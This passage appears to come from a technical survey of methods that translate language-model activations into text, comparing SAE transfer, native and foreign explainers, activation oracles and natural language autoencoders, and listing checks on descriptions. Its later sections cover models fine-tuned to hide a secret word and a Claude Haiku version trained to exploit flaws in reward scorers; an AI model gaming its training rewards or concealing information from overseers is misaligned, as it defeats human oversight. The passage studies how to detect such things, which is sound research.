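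SAE features come without labels. The usual way to label one is to run the model on a large amount of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes many such labels, but Meng and colleagues found them unreliable. Of the 200 random Gemma-3-27B features they inspected, 155 had no coherent pattern in their top passages, and only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

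A decoder that describes $w_i$ directly avoids the search through text. A direction also doesn't come from a particular input sentence, so the decoder can't do well by reconstructing the source model's input, as it can with a whole hidden state. Anyone can check the description by testing whether the feature is active on new text that fits it.

A direction $v$ translates to $Wv$, without the map's constant, but its length then needs care. Meng and colleagues rescale every translated direction before adding it to the decoder's hidden states:

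$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the decoder's own states at that point in the prompt, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Some rescaling is necessary, because scores fell sharply when $\alpha$ was 0.01, but it can hide a failed translation. Suppose the decoder has no counterpart for a feature, and the map shrinks a direction of length 1 to (0.02, 0.01). Rescaling turns this into (0.89, 0.45), so the decoder receives a meaningless remainder at the same strength as a well-translated feature. Comparing $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ with its typical value for other features would reveal some of these cases.

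### Moving a whole SAE between models

Chen and colleagues moved entire SAEs from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. They fitted one affine map from the smaller model's space to the larger one's and another back, with a penalty when the two maps failed to invert each other. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, they map a hidden state down, run the SAE, and map the result back up. Every step except $\sigma$ is affine, so the procedure is equivalent to a new SAE for the large model, with decoder directions $W_{\mathrm{up}}w_i$.

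The maps themselves worked fairly well between middle layers. The first half of GPT-2 small, joined to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, had a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. Gorbett and Jana's middle-layer experiment lacked this kind of test, which succeeded here, though the two models are close relatives. The corresponding hybrid of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B did worse, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

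The transferred SAEs lost much more. The table compares each SAE on its original model with the same SAE moved to the larger one. "Added loss" is how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the hidden state.

| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, moved | Added loss, original | Added loss, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
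| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The smaller model's width seems to matter little for the loss, although Chen and colleagues partly blame it because a moved SAE can only use as many independent directions as the smaller model has coordinates. When they mapped the larger model's states down and back up without an SAE in between, the loss rose by only 0.15 for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma. A more likely cause is that the SAE learned to reconstruct the smaller model's own states. The mapped states may carry information in directions that the smaller model hardly uses, and the SAE would discard it.

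A moved SAE is still a good starting point for training. Training from one instead of from random weights took 30 to 50 percent less computation to explain about 90 percent of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations. This saving accounts for the computation needed to fit the maps, but assumes that someone has already trained the small model's SAE.

Individual directions had mixed success. Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes built on a few SAE features still worked after the move, although those for programming code and language identification mostly needed retraining. The steering vectors, which make a model answer in a particular language, worked well for some languages and failed for others. These are the percentages of Gemma-2-2B's answers in the intended language:

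| Language | Its own steering vector | Vector moved from Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 |
| French | 83 | 77 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 |

A language's vector tended to transfer better the more often the language appeared in OpenWebText, the text used to fit the maps. A fitted map can be expected to handle directions poorly if they hardly vary in the text used to fit it.

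Chen and colleagues also compared features for structure with features for meaning. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, and counted a feature as structural if it was active in every version. In GPT-2, structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning, which most need a description, tended to transfer either well or badly.

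### Gemma features through a 27-billion-parameter decoder

Meng and colleagues translated features from smaller models into a larger one to describe them. They fine-tuned the upper layers of Gemma-3-27B to write explanations of its own features, then used fitted maps to give it features from Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the two small models to explain their own features, using 24,000 labelled examples for each.

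A language model judged whether each explanation agreed with the Neuronpedia label. It accepted explanations that were broader or narrower than the label, or closely associated with it. The test used only features whose labels had passed a quality filter, so scores on a random sample of features would probably be lower. These are the percentages of explanations that agreed:

| Source | Decoder | Standard filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, prioritized features |
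|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | itself | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | itself | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | itself | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

(The last column contains 200 features that the SAE's training gave priority to. The other two contain 1,000 each.)

The 27B model did better than the 1B model on the 1B model's features, but the advantage is small and uncertain. With 1,000 features, each score near 18 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 27B model was also trained on 48,000 examples, twice as many as the 1B model. On the standard set, a version of the 1B model trained on 12,000 examples scored 19.6 percent, more than the 27B model. The scores in the last column are biased towards the 27B model, because Meng and colleagues used those 200 features to choose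 which version of the map to keep.

For the 4B model, native decoding scored 5 to 7 points higher than foreign decoding on all three sets. The foreign decoder's writing ability is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same 27B model scored 56.1 on its own features under the strict filter, compared with 32.1 on the 4B model's features and 17.4 on the 1B model's. The map probably accounts for much of this drop, although small models may also have features that are harder to describe. For the 1B model, the foreign decoder may have scored higher than the native one mainly because the native one did so poorly.

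All three models belong to the Gemma 3 family and share a tokenizer. Unrelated models would probably be harder to connect. There is little evidence about them beyond the small test that used features from Qwen and a describing model made for Gemma.

### Five explainers for Llama's features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of native and foreign decoders. (Its lead author is not the Li of the Ministral experiment.) The paper proposes the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The hypothesis is about which decoder works best, not about privileged information, which is what the source's activations contain beyond its input.

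Five models were trained to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B: a copy of it, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, its chat version, the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B. Each received a feature's direction as a soft token at the embedding layer and learned to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. For the 70B model and Qwen, the direction first passed through a translation matrix, with a separate matrix for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These matrices started from random values and were trained along with the explainer. A second version for the 70B model started from matrices fitted on ordinary web text to map Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to the 70B model's.

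They tested the explainers on 1,550 new features and on whole hidden states, which the explainers had never seen in training. For features, a language model judged how closely each description matched the label. Whole hidden states have no labels, so another model used the description to predict how active the vector would be at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. Both scores are percentages, but the two columns are not comparable with each other:

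| Explainer | New features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (native) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted map | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | | 38.9 |

The lookup finds the labelled training feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the vector, and returns its label. It needs no translation or trained decoder, yet it beat every foreign explainer in the table on whole hidden states. If a labelled SAE already exists for the source, the lookup is worth trying before training a foreign decoder.

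The labels were noisy here too. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 of the native explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored zero and blamed the explainer for only about 28. Another 18 involved features too rarely active to describe well. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label mentioned technical terms about computing. Bad labels lower every explainer's score, so they probably affect the ranking less than the scores.

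### The map or the decoder?

The two versions of the 70B model differ only in whether the map started out random or fitted, so comparing them helps to separate a bad translation from a bad decoder. On features, the random version was 12.3 points behind the native explainer, and the fitted version was 2.1 points behind. On whole hidden states, the gaps were 37.1 and 15.9 points. At least 83 percent of the random version's gap on features, and 57 percent of its gap on whole hidden states, therefore came from the map rather than the decoder.

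The decoder isn't necessarily the cause of the remaining gap either. Li, Guo and colleagues fitted each map between layers with the same number, so they paired layer 16 of the 8B model, which is halfway up, with layer 16 of the 70B model, which is only a fifth of the way up. Matching layers by relative depth might work better. To save compute, the team also trained the 70B model only through LoRA, whereas they trained all of Qwen's weights.

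Qwen's deficit can't be divided in the same way because no version of Qwen used a fitted map. The paper gives a difference in width as the reason for using a random map, but both models have a width of 4,096. The effect of the amount of training data does suggest that learning the translation was a large part of Qwen's difficulty. With 1,024 examples per layer, 0.8 percent of the total, the native explainer reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores across the tests, while Qwen reached only 24 to 66 percent of its own.

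Foreign explainers may also have done so much worse on whole hidden states because they need a learned map. Hidden states often share a large average component, which is absent from the training data of a map trained only on feature directions. The fitted map was trained on whole hidden states and helped most on them. The decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* came close to native decoding with an adapter trained on whole hidden states, so a gap this large isn't inevitable.

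### Does skill depend on similarity?

Li, Guo and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the source model's. Dot-product similarity to Llama-3.1-8B was 97 percent for Llama-3-8B, 85 percent for the chat version, 21 percent for the 70B model with its fitted map, and 0.1 percent for Qwen. The trend is based on very few models, and all the similar ones are Llamas.

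This measure also depends on the models' coordinates. A rotated copy of Llama-3.1-8B would have a similarity of about zero to the original, even though it computes the same thing. So the finding may only mean that a decoder does well when the vectors are in coordinates it already uses. Llama-3-8B's result supports this reading, because it is a different model but did about as well as the native explainer.

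Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually start an explainer from a copy of the source because this tends to work better. They take this as a sign that the source already encodes much of what is needed to interpret its own activations. The advantage could also come from the copy sharing the source's coordinates. Training a rotated twin with a random map would help decide between these explanations. If the twin did as badly as a foreign model, the copy's advantage would come mostly from shared coordinates.

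Two other tasks show a native advantage that coordinates can't fully explain. In one, Li, Guo and colleagues replaced some of the source's hidden states with states from another prompt, and the explainer had to predict whether and how the source's answer would change. In the other, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. These are the percentages of completely correct predictions:

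| Task | Source | Qwen3-8B explains | Llama-3.1-8B explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced states | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Replaced states | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so neither was the better explainer overall. The hint task uses no activations, so a poor map can't have caused the gap there. In the other task, Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 59.9 percent of the time even without the inserted vector, more often than Llama predicted them with it. A copy of the source tends to respond to a text as the source does, which helps it predict the source's answers. Describing a feature involves no such text, so this advantage probably matters less there.

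Using a decoder similar to the source model may also have a drawback. Guo, Ruis and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* that models trained to explain a similar model's predictions often explained their own behaviour more faithfully than that model's. The experiments didn't test explanations of features, but if the same happens there, a closely related decoder could write accurate-sounding descriptions that fit itself better than the source.

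### When a larger decoder is worth it

A larger foreign decoder makes the most sense when the source model is too weak to write good explanations, as Gemma-3-1B seems to be. It also helps when the source has no labelled features to train a native explainer on. The two models should preferably belong to the same family.

For sources with 4 billion parameters or more, native decoding has worked better so far, and size alone hasn't made up for a poor map. An instruction-tuned version of the source can also serve as the native decoder. When Li, Guo and colleagues repeated the feature test with Gemma-2-9B as the source, a copy of it scored 43.5, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, and the lookup scored about 33. Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, apparently because it was close enough to the source to decode its features and better at describing them. With Llama as the source, the chat version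 did slightly worse than the plain copy, so it is worth trying both.

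## Testing whether a description comes from the source model

A decoder can describe a hidden state correctly without drawing on the source model's knowledge. It may recover the input text from the activation and add the answer from its own training, as in the example of Alice's country. It may even predict the answer from the question alone.

The answer can therefore come from the source's knowledge, from input text recovered from the activation, or from the decoder's own knowledge, and the last two often work together. We can write the process as

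$$\text{description} = D\big(S(x),\,q\big)$$

where $S$ is the source model, $x$ the text, $q$ the question, and $D$ the translation and decoder together. Most tests change $x$ from one question to the next, which changes the text and the source's state at the same time. To find out whether the description depends on what the source knows, one has to change $S$ and keep everything else the same.

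### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues, who also tried Ministral as a decoder for Llama, tested how much of a decoder's success depends on activations. They used the same six kinds of fact, with Llama-3.1-8B as both source and decoder. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the text and the question, but no activations.

They then tested whether text recovered from the activations would be enough. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15. An ordinary Llama answered the questions from the reconstructed text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

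| Fact | Trained decoder, activations | Llama, original text | Llama, reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| A food's country | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| An athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| An athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| A product's company | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| A star's constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The last two columns are almost identical, so for these questions the hidden states were practically as good as the text. Because the averages are tied, these questions can't show whether the trained decoder worked by recovering the text or by conveying the source's knowledge.

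The trained decoder beat the text-only model on the two questions about athletes by statistically significant margins. Privileged information is one possible reason. Another is the 20-token limit on answers, which may have favored the decoder because it had learned in training to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often starts with a longer sentence. With Ministral as both source and decoder, the text-only model scored higher on average, 68 percent to 61.

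Recovering the text from a single hidden state is harder. Answers based on these reconstructions were correct about 31 percent of the time at best, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had one attempt per decoder layer, and it did much worse with a single attempt.

### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the source model on generated biographies and interviews of invented people. These texts gave each person a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. In the first version of the dataset, PersonaQA, the facts fit what a person's name would suggest. The second version shuffles the facts among the people. In the third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the people and the answers are made up.

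At first, only the source learned these facts. In two later tests, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the decoder on an extended Fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. The source knew the facts in one of these tests but not in the other. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of fact:

| Facts | Which model learned them | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
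|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the name | source | 33 | 23 |
| Shuffled | source | 4 | 12 |
| Fantasy | source | 0 | 0 |
| Fantasy, at most ten answers | both | 24 | 35 |
| Fantasy, at most ten answers | decoder | 27 | 37 |

The trained decoder was apparently guessing a country from the name, so the first row is not good evidence that it conveyed what the source had learned. It named the right country 72 percent of the time before the shuffle but only 3 percent afterward, even though the source was just as knowledgeable. When Li and colleagues gave it activations from the source that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

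The zeros for the Fantasy facts are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues checked that the source had learned the facts, but the decoder would have had to spell out made-up words it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test in this respect because its answers are ordinary words.

The source model may also have learned a fact without retrieving it in the layers under study. For example, a person's favourite board game may never enter the hidden state if nothing in the text makes it relevant. In the later test, where both models had learned the facts, a simple classifier trained on the source's hidden states was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, with up to ten possible answers. The information may have been only weakly present, so a decoder's failure to report it doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the decoder.

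The last row is the clearest evidence of a problem. The source had never learned these facts, so a decoder that conveyed only the source's knowledge would score 0. The scores on the six kinds of fact ranged from 12 to 50 percent. On average they were slightly higher than when the source also knew the facts, so the source's knowledge did not visibly raise them.

These scores probably exaggerate how often the decoder recalled facts about a particular person. With ten equally common answers, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Patchscopes gets 32 attempts with Llama as the decoder. If these were independent guesses, at least one would be right about 97 percent of the time ($1-0.9^{32}$), though in practice the attempts are far from independent. Even so, a lucky guess from a memorized list of answers still comes from the decoder.

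### Why a foreign decoder is more exposed

In Li and colleagues' PersonaQA experiments, the source and the decoder started from the same base model, so the decoder needed no translation of the source's representations, and the two models had much the same knowledge apart from the planted facts. When such a decoder fills a gap from its own training, it will often give the same answer the source would have given, so the description is right about the source by luck.

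A decoder from another model has different knowledge because it was trained on different data, and it may be much larger or newer than the source. A decoder with 14 billion parameters can name a constellation that a source with one billion parameters never learned, and a researcher would wrongly credit the source with that knowledge. If the source has learned about a recent election and the decoder hasn't, the decoder may recover the country from the hidden state but name the previous president, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the source hadn't learned the result.

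The mismatch also has an advantage. If a decoder that doesn't know a fact still names it reliably, the fact must have come through the activation. The exam answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave through the smallest Gemma's language head are a natural example, because that Gemma model did no better than guessing on its own. (Ministral's failure to decode Llama's activations is less informative here, since a failed translation conveys neither text nor knowledge.)

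Systems trained to reconstruct the input text, such as UAV, are the most likely to produce descriptions that reflect that text rather than the source model's processing of it, because their training rewards recovering the text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* therefore presents the system as a readout of what a representation contains, not as a causal explanation of what the source model does.

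UAV's test questions cover only the source model's input text. Testing whether the translation also preserves anything Llama added would require questions that can't be answered from the text, and a version of Llama whose answers Qwen couldn't predict.

### Activation oracles and text inversion

More varied training may help a decoder convey what the source knows. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about system prompts (the standing instructions a chat model receives), classifying texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the hidden states they received. Each decoder was a fine-tuned copy of the model whose hidden states it received.

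Karvonen and colleagues then gave the oracles activations from other fine-tuned versions of that model. Some of these played Taboo, a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time from activations on text that didn't contain it, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles also recovered some biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning, the kind of knowledge Li and colleagues' decoders missed.

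Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) argued in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that many apparent successes come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text near the hidden state and paraphrases it. Oracles are heavily trained to recover nearby text, since about 600,000 of the million training examples consist of predicting it.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer online write-up, describes several tests in which nearby text wouldn't help the oracle, with Qwen3-32B as the source. One test used 25 pairs of problems, in which one version was complete and the other lacked a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the source's answers to both versions, although the source had the missing fact in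 only one. When asked about missing information, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of hidden state apart would make this test stronger. Without one, we don't know whether the states at those neutral phrases contained the difference. In an arithmetic test, the source had to answer without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer beforehand. The oracle suggested 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the answer was −8,369.

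Another test used moments when the source was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of the oracle's explanations were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that another language model could explain from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained. In 15 passages, they also replaced the source's mistake with a different one, without changing the words whose activations the oracle received. Whenever the oracle's explanation changed to match the new mistake, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

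The oracles did detect some things that the text didn't show. When the researchers slightly steered the source model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the source's writing visibly changed. So activation oracles can convey information about the source's state, but a correct answer is weak evidence of this if the nearby text suggests the same answer.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* addresses the problem during training by choosing questions that an oracle can't answer through text inversion. This modestly reduced vagueness and false claims.

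### Natural language autoencoders

Nobody can look up what a hidden state contains, so Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* proposes judging a description by whether another model can rebuild the hidden state from it. This approach doesn't need questions with known answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method with two copies of the source model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state $h$ as a soft token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It processes the description, and an affine map turns its last hidden state into an estimate of $h$. Training minimizes the average squared error

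$$\|h-\mathrm{reconstructor}(z)\|^2$$

Claude Opus 4.5 first writes summaries of many texts, guessing what a language model would attend to at the end of each. The two copies then learn to convert between hidden states and these summaries. After this warm-up, the reconstructions typically account for 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the hidden states. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. This raises the variance explained to between 60 and 80 percent.

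UAV is trained to convey the text, but this objective rewards anything that helps rebuild the hidden state, including information that the source added. It still doesn't guarantee accuracy. Quoting the input also helps with reconstruction, and the descriptions sometimes quote it. Including information that accounts for little variance barely increases the reward. In the earlier example of a lost coordinate, a description that gave only the topic would already explain 99 percent of the variance.

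The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer might draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

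One experiment shows how hard it is to rule out that a description comes from the verbalizer's own knowledge. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, partly from invented documents about an Oxford study, to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, and they helped an AI agent find the cause of the behaviour. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that version of Haiku, so it could have named the study from its own memory of the documents.

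### Concealed words in fine-tuned copies

A verbalizer that has never learned the secret avoids this problem. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to play Taboo with "moon", "ship" and "snow" as the secret words. They then applied the published verbalizers for the original models to these copies without further training.

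They gave the three copies of each model the same four prompts, which asked for the secret without containing any of the three words. The descriptions named a copy's own word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. In the formula, only $S$ differed between the copies. The text was the same, so text inversion can't explain the result. The decoder's own knowledge can't explain it either, because a verbalizer that tended to mention the moon would have done so for all three copies.

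This is good evidence that a decoder can convey information specific to the source. But the descriptions were much less reliable as explanations. For one prompt asking for the secret word, the verbalizer for Gemma-3-12B described the three copies' states as word puzzles or trivia about the moon, ships and snow. It had the right words, but the excerpts don't mention that the model was hiding anything. A researcher who didn't know the secret would also have to notice the word among many descriptions that leave it out.

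*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* isolates the effect of fine-tuning more directly. It runs the same text through a fine-tuned copy and the original model, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and gives the verbalizer the difference:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{copy}}(x)-h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Subtracting one state from the other cancels much of what they share, including information about the text. The descriptions of these differences recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the model had processed only standard formatting and a short generic instruction. After light fine-tuning, the verbalizers still reconstructed the copies' activations well, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model.

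These results look better than those from PersonaQA-Fantasy, but the tasks are very different. Playing Taboo strongly encourages a model to represent its secret word throughout a conversation, and the word is an ordinary one that the verbalizer can easily produce.

None of these successes involved a foreign decoder. The verbalizers and oracles all started as copies of a model closely related to the source, so they could use its hidden states without a map. A foreign decoder needs a map, and one fitted only on the original model might discard what fine-tuning changed. To test this, researchers could train a UAV adapter on the original Llama's activations and apply it unchanged to Taboo versions of Llama. If Qwen named each version's own word much more often than the others' words, that would be direct evidence that source-specific information can reach a foreign decoder.

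### Changing the source to test a description

A description may depend on the source model and still describe something the model doesn't use. To test for this, a researcher can change the source model's state in a way that should alter its behaviour if the description is right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to continue. At the end of the line, the verbalizer's description suggested that Claude was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Anyone could guess that from the text, so the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, and included a house and cheese. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's hidden state. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most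 common endings.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely regardless of what Claude was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number but revealed in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. They then edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead. Steering with the resulting vector produced odd numbers much more often than steering with a random vector, even though the edit included no instruction to choose an odd number. The researchers caution that Claude's behaviour on this prompt is fragile and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

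### Six checks, roughly from cheapest to most demanding

1. Give the decoder the text and the question without the activation. If it does just as well, the test can't show that the source contributed anything beyond the text, however high the score. It is also worth leaving out both the text and the activation. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, so its answers evidently came from its own weights.

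2. Replace each activation with one from a different text and keep the question. If the score hardly drops, the decoder is relying on the question or on what answers usually look like. A stricter version uses activations from the same words in different contexts, as in the test with missing information. Suppose a classifier can tell those activations apart but the decoder's answers don't change. The decoder is then probably recovering nearby words and missing the rest of the source's state.

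3. Plant facts in the source alone. Fine-tune several copies of the source on different facts, so that each copy serves as a control for the others, and choose answers that are ordinary words with many alternatives. If the decoder can't report the facts, first train a classifier to find them in the source's hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, the translation or the decoder has lost the information, and a second classifier on the translated states can show which. If the first classifier fails too, the source may not have retrieved the facts, and the result says little about the decoder.

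4. Test facts that the decoder knows and the source doesn't. If the decoder still reports them, its descriptions overstate what the source knows. Only the first answer should count, and the researcher should compare the score with guessing. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary, because a foreign decoder already knows many things that the source doesn't. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently, and checking whether the source's activations change the decoder's response.

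5. Repeat the reading with a second decoder, preferably from another model family and with separately trained weights. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong or has missed something. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name a particular concept, usually with confidence, although an ordinary oracle could still recover it from the same activations. A decoder's silence is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two decoders that recover the same input text may add the same fact to it.

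6. Use the description to predict how a change to the source's state will affect its behaviour, then make the change and compare it with a random change of the same size. If the prediction fails, the description may be wrong, or it may be about information that the source holds but doesn't use. The intervention may also have been in the wrong place. Replacing the whole hidden state with the reconstructed "mouse" version had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.
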